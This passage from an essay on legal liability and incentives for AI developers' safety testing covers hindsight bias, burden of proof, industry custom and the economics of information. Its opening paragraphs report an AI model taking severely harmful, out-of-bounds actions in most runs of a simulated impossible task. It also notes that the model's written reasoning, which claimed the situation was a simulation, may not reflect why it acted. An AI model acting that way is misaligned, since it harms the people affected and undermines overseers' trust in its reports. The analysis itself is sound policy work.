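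A suitable test might have found the hazard quickly. When Anthropic later simulated an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one such action. But Anthropic designed the simulation after learning what had gone wrong, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also believed something about the situation was fake. The 82% rate therefore overstates how often an ordinary search would have produced such an action.

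The result could have changed which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained one version partly on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. A clear warning before release would have been a strong reason to choose the other version.

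The evidence does not show that Anthropic should have searched harder for this behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The criticism is stronger for Mythos 5, because warnings had accumulated and running an impossible task a few times would have taken little effort. But the criticism still depends on whether anyone would have thought of that task without knowing about the incidents.

### Hindsight and the records made at the time

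Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was easier to predict than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and told some of them an outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed how hindsight bias affects judgements of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. A procedure meant to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

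Experts can make a related error. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists reviewed descriptions of other doctors' work. When the researchers changed a patient's injury from temporary to permanent and left the care the same, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

Telling a court or review panel to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better method is to give independent testers the developer's records up to the release date, without revealing which hazard was later found, and ask what further tests they would have required. If most of them name the missing test, the developer should probably have run it. If hardly any do, the test may look obvious only because of the accident.

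Judging whether the search was too small requires good records from the developer. The records should list the hazards the developer considered, the tests it ran and those it rejected, its estimates of each test's cost and chance of success, and the date of each decision. An estimate written before release is more credible than one written afterwards, because its author did not know which hazard would matter.

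Even a complete record can mislead. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's written reasoning is recorded at the time, but it may not be a true account of why the model acted.

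### Who has to prove that the search was enough

Records matter more in Britain because section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act puts part of the burden of proof on a company accused of failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable. Prosecutors must first prove that the company exposed people to a risk. The company then has to show that, more likely than not, doing more was not reasonably practicable.

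If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether another week of red-teaming would have been reasonably practicable, a developer prosecuted under section 3 would lose because it could not prove its defence. A victim suing the same developer for negligence would also lose, because the victim normally has to prove a civil claim.

Section 40 applies only where the duty is qualified by what is practicable. If section 6 requires designers to do the necessary research regardless of cost, section 40 would not apply to that duty, and prosecutors would have to prove that the missing research was necessary.

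A developer may also argue that its competitors searched no harder. The best-known answer is *The T.J. Hooper*, which an American appeal court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when the barges sank in a gale. With working radio receivers, the tugs' masters would have heard the forecasts and taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs liable because the sets were cheap and useful. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

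Common practice is still evidence, since it shows what other informed people thought worthwhile and which methods were available. It is weaker evidence if those people all relied on the same source. The Next Web reported over the summer that breaches at three AI labs involved one vendor. If all three labs simply trusted that vendor, their agreement is little more than one company's judgement.

### The incentive not to look

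A company that expects a court to examine its search may search more carefully, or it may avoid learning anything that a court could use against it. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analyses how liability rules affect this choice. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014) summarises his results and extends the model.

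In their version, an activity is either dangerous or safe, and whoever carries it out can learn which before deciding how much care to take. The information is valuable because it allows more care when the activity is dangerous and less when it is safe. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, and Shavell showed that this gives the company the right incentive to investigate and to take care. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider the decision to investigate as well as the care taken.

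An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hazard that would cause $1 billion of harm. A $5 million search would show for certain whether the hazard exists, and a $120 million safeguard would prevent 80% of the harm. Without a search, the safeguard would prevent $80 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs, so an ordinary cost-benefit test does not require it. The table gives the developer's expected costs, assuming that a negligent developer pays for all the harm.

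| Rule | Without a search | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $37 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | Nothing | $17 million |
| Negligence, judged by what a search would have revealed | $100 million | $17 million |

If courts judge the developer only by what it knew, it saves $17 million by not searching. Under either of the other rules, searching is much cheaper than not searching. The last rule can even encourage too much searching, as Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another paper, because a developer that meets the standard does not pay for the harm that remains. In the example, it would pay up to $88 million for a search that saves society only $68 million.

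Gross disproportion also gives a developer less reason to avoid searching. At a factor of 10, a developer that accepts the 10% estimate has to install the safeguard even if it has not searched, so searching first would save it $103 million. But a developer that can reject the estimate by claiming it had no reason to suspect the hazard still saves money by not searching.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to search again. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that a risk-averse company with access to insurance may prefer not to learn how dangerous its activity is, even if finding out costs nothing. A company that finds out may learn that its activity is the dangerous, expensive kind, whereas an uninformed company can insure against that possibility. Insurers that raise premiums after claims restore some of the incentive.

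The model assumes that courts can perfectly verify how much care a company took. In practice, victims need evidence, and a developer's own tests may supply it. A company can cite its tests as proof of care, but Ramakrishnan warns that the same tests may help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment. American makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face a similar temptation not to test or disclose, but they also have regulators that can require them to do so.

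Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve this problem because evidence that a product causes harm is even more costly to a company that must pay regardless of fault. It could also encourage riskier releases, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, because the developer would then have no usage logs that might prove criminals used the model in an attack.

Horvath expects liability to have the opposite effect. Manufacturers of medical devices already have a commercial reason not to run trials, since a bad result can reduce sales. By one estimate he cites, the average main trial for a high-risk device costs $31 million and takes 57 months. Most devices of intermediate risk reach the American market by a quicker route, and apart from laboratory tests, only about 8% of them have trial evidence of safety. Lawsuits could push their makers to produce more of this evidence.

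Horvath found that courts have increasingly blocked such lawsuits under "comment k", a 1965 exception for useful products that nobody can make completely safe. They often dismiss a case before the victim can demand the company's documents. In his data, 69% of these early dismissals involved devices approved by the quicker route.

Horvath and Ramakrishnan could both be right. A company has a reason to test if it must pay for harm whether or not it looked for the hazard, and a reason not to test if it must pay more because of what its files contain. Neither has measured how large these effects are among AI developers. Horvath studied court decisions rather than how many trials manufacturers ran, and Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and from experience with other dangerous products.

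### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws for legislatures to consider. A developer that harms someone through negligence could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had hired no evaluators could be personally liable. A developer could also face penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe.

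He doubts that these measures would be enough, because they take effect only after somebody has been hurt and won a case. A developer worth $5 billion also has little more financial reason to avoid causing $2 trillion of harm than $200 billion, since either would bankrupt it. And a company could avoid the penalty by hiring evaluators but giving them only three days and access only through a chat window.

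He also proposes letting a jury infer negligence without further evidence when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, much as section 40 requires. Under either version, a developer would benefit less from having nothing on file, because victims would no longer depend on its records to prove their case.

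The objection is that victims would have less reason to look for internal documents, which have often exposed dangerous products. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but thinks it unfair to make people with good claims find those documents for the public's benefit. Victims seeking punitive damages would still have a reason to investigate.

Horvath would ideally give the US Food and Drug Administration more power to require trials, either after a serious recall, after a set number of modifications to a type of device, or after a set period. The recall rule would apply only after people had been injured, and any of these rules could slow innovation. He considers them politically unlikely, so he wants courts to apply comment k case by case instead. A rule based on the number of modifications would suit AI products that change every few weeks, if the regulator ignored trivial updates.

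A legislature could also stop victims from using a developer's safety tests as evidence. That would remove one reason not to test, but it would deprive courts of the records they need to answer the four questions. A narrower rule could protect a developer from punitive damages for a hazard that it found, reported promptly and tried to control.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate before harm occurs, and give independent parties the power to check that they do. Such a duty makes it harder for a company to remain deliberately ignorant, but the regulator still has to decide how much investigation to require.
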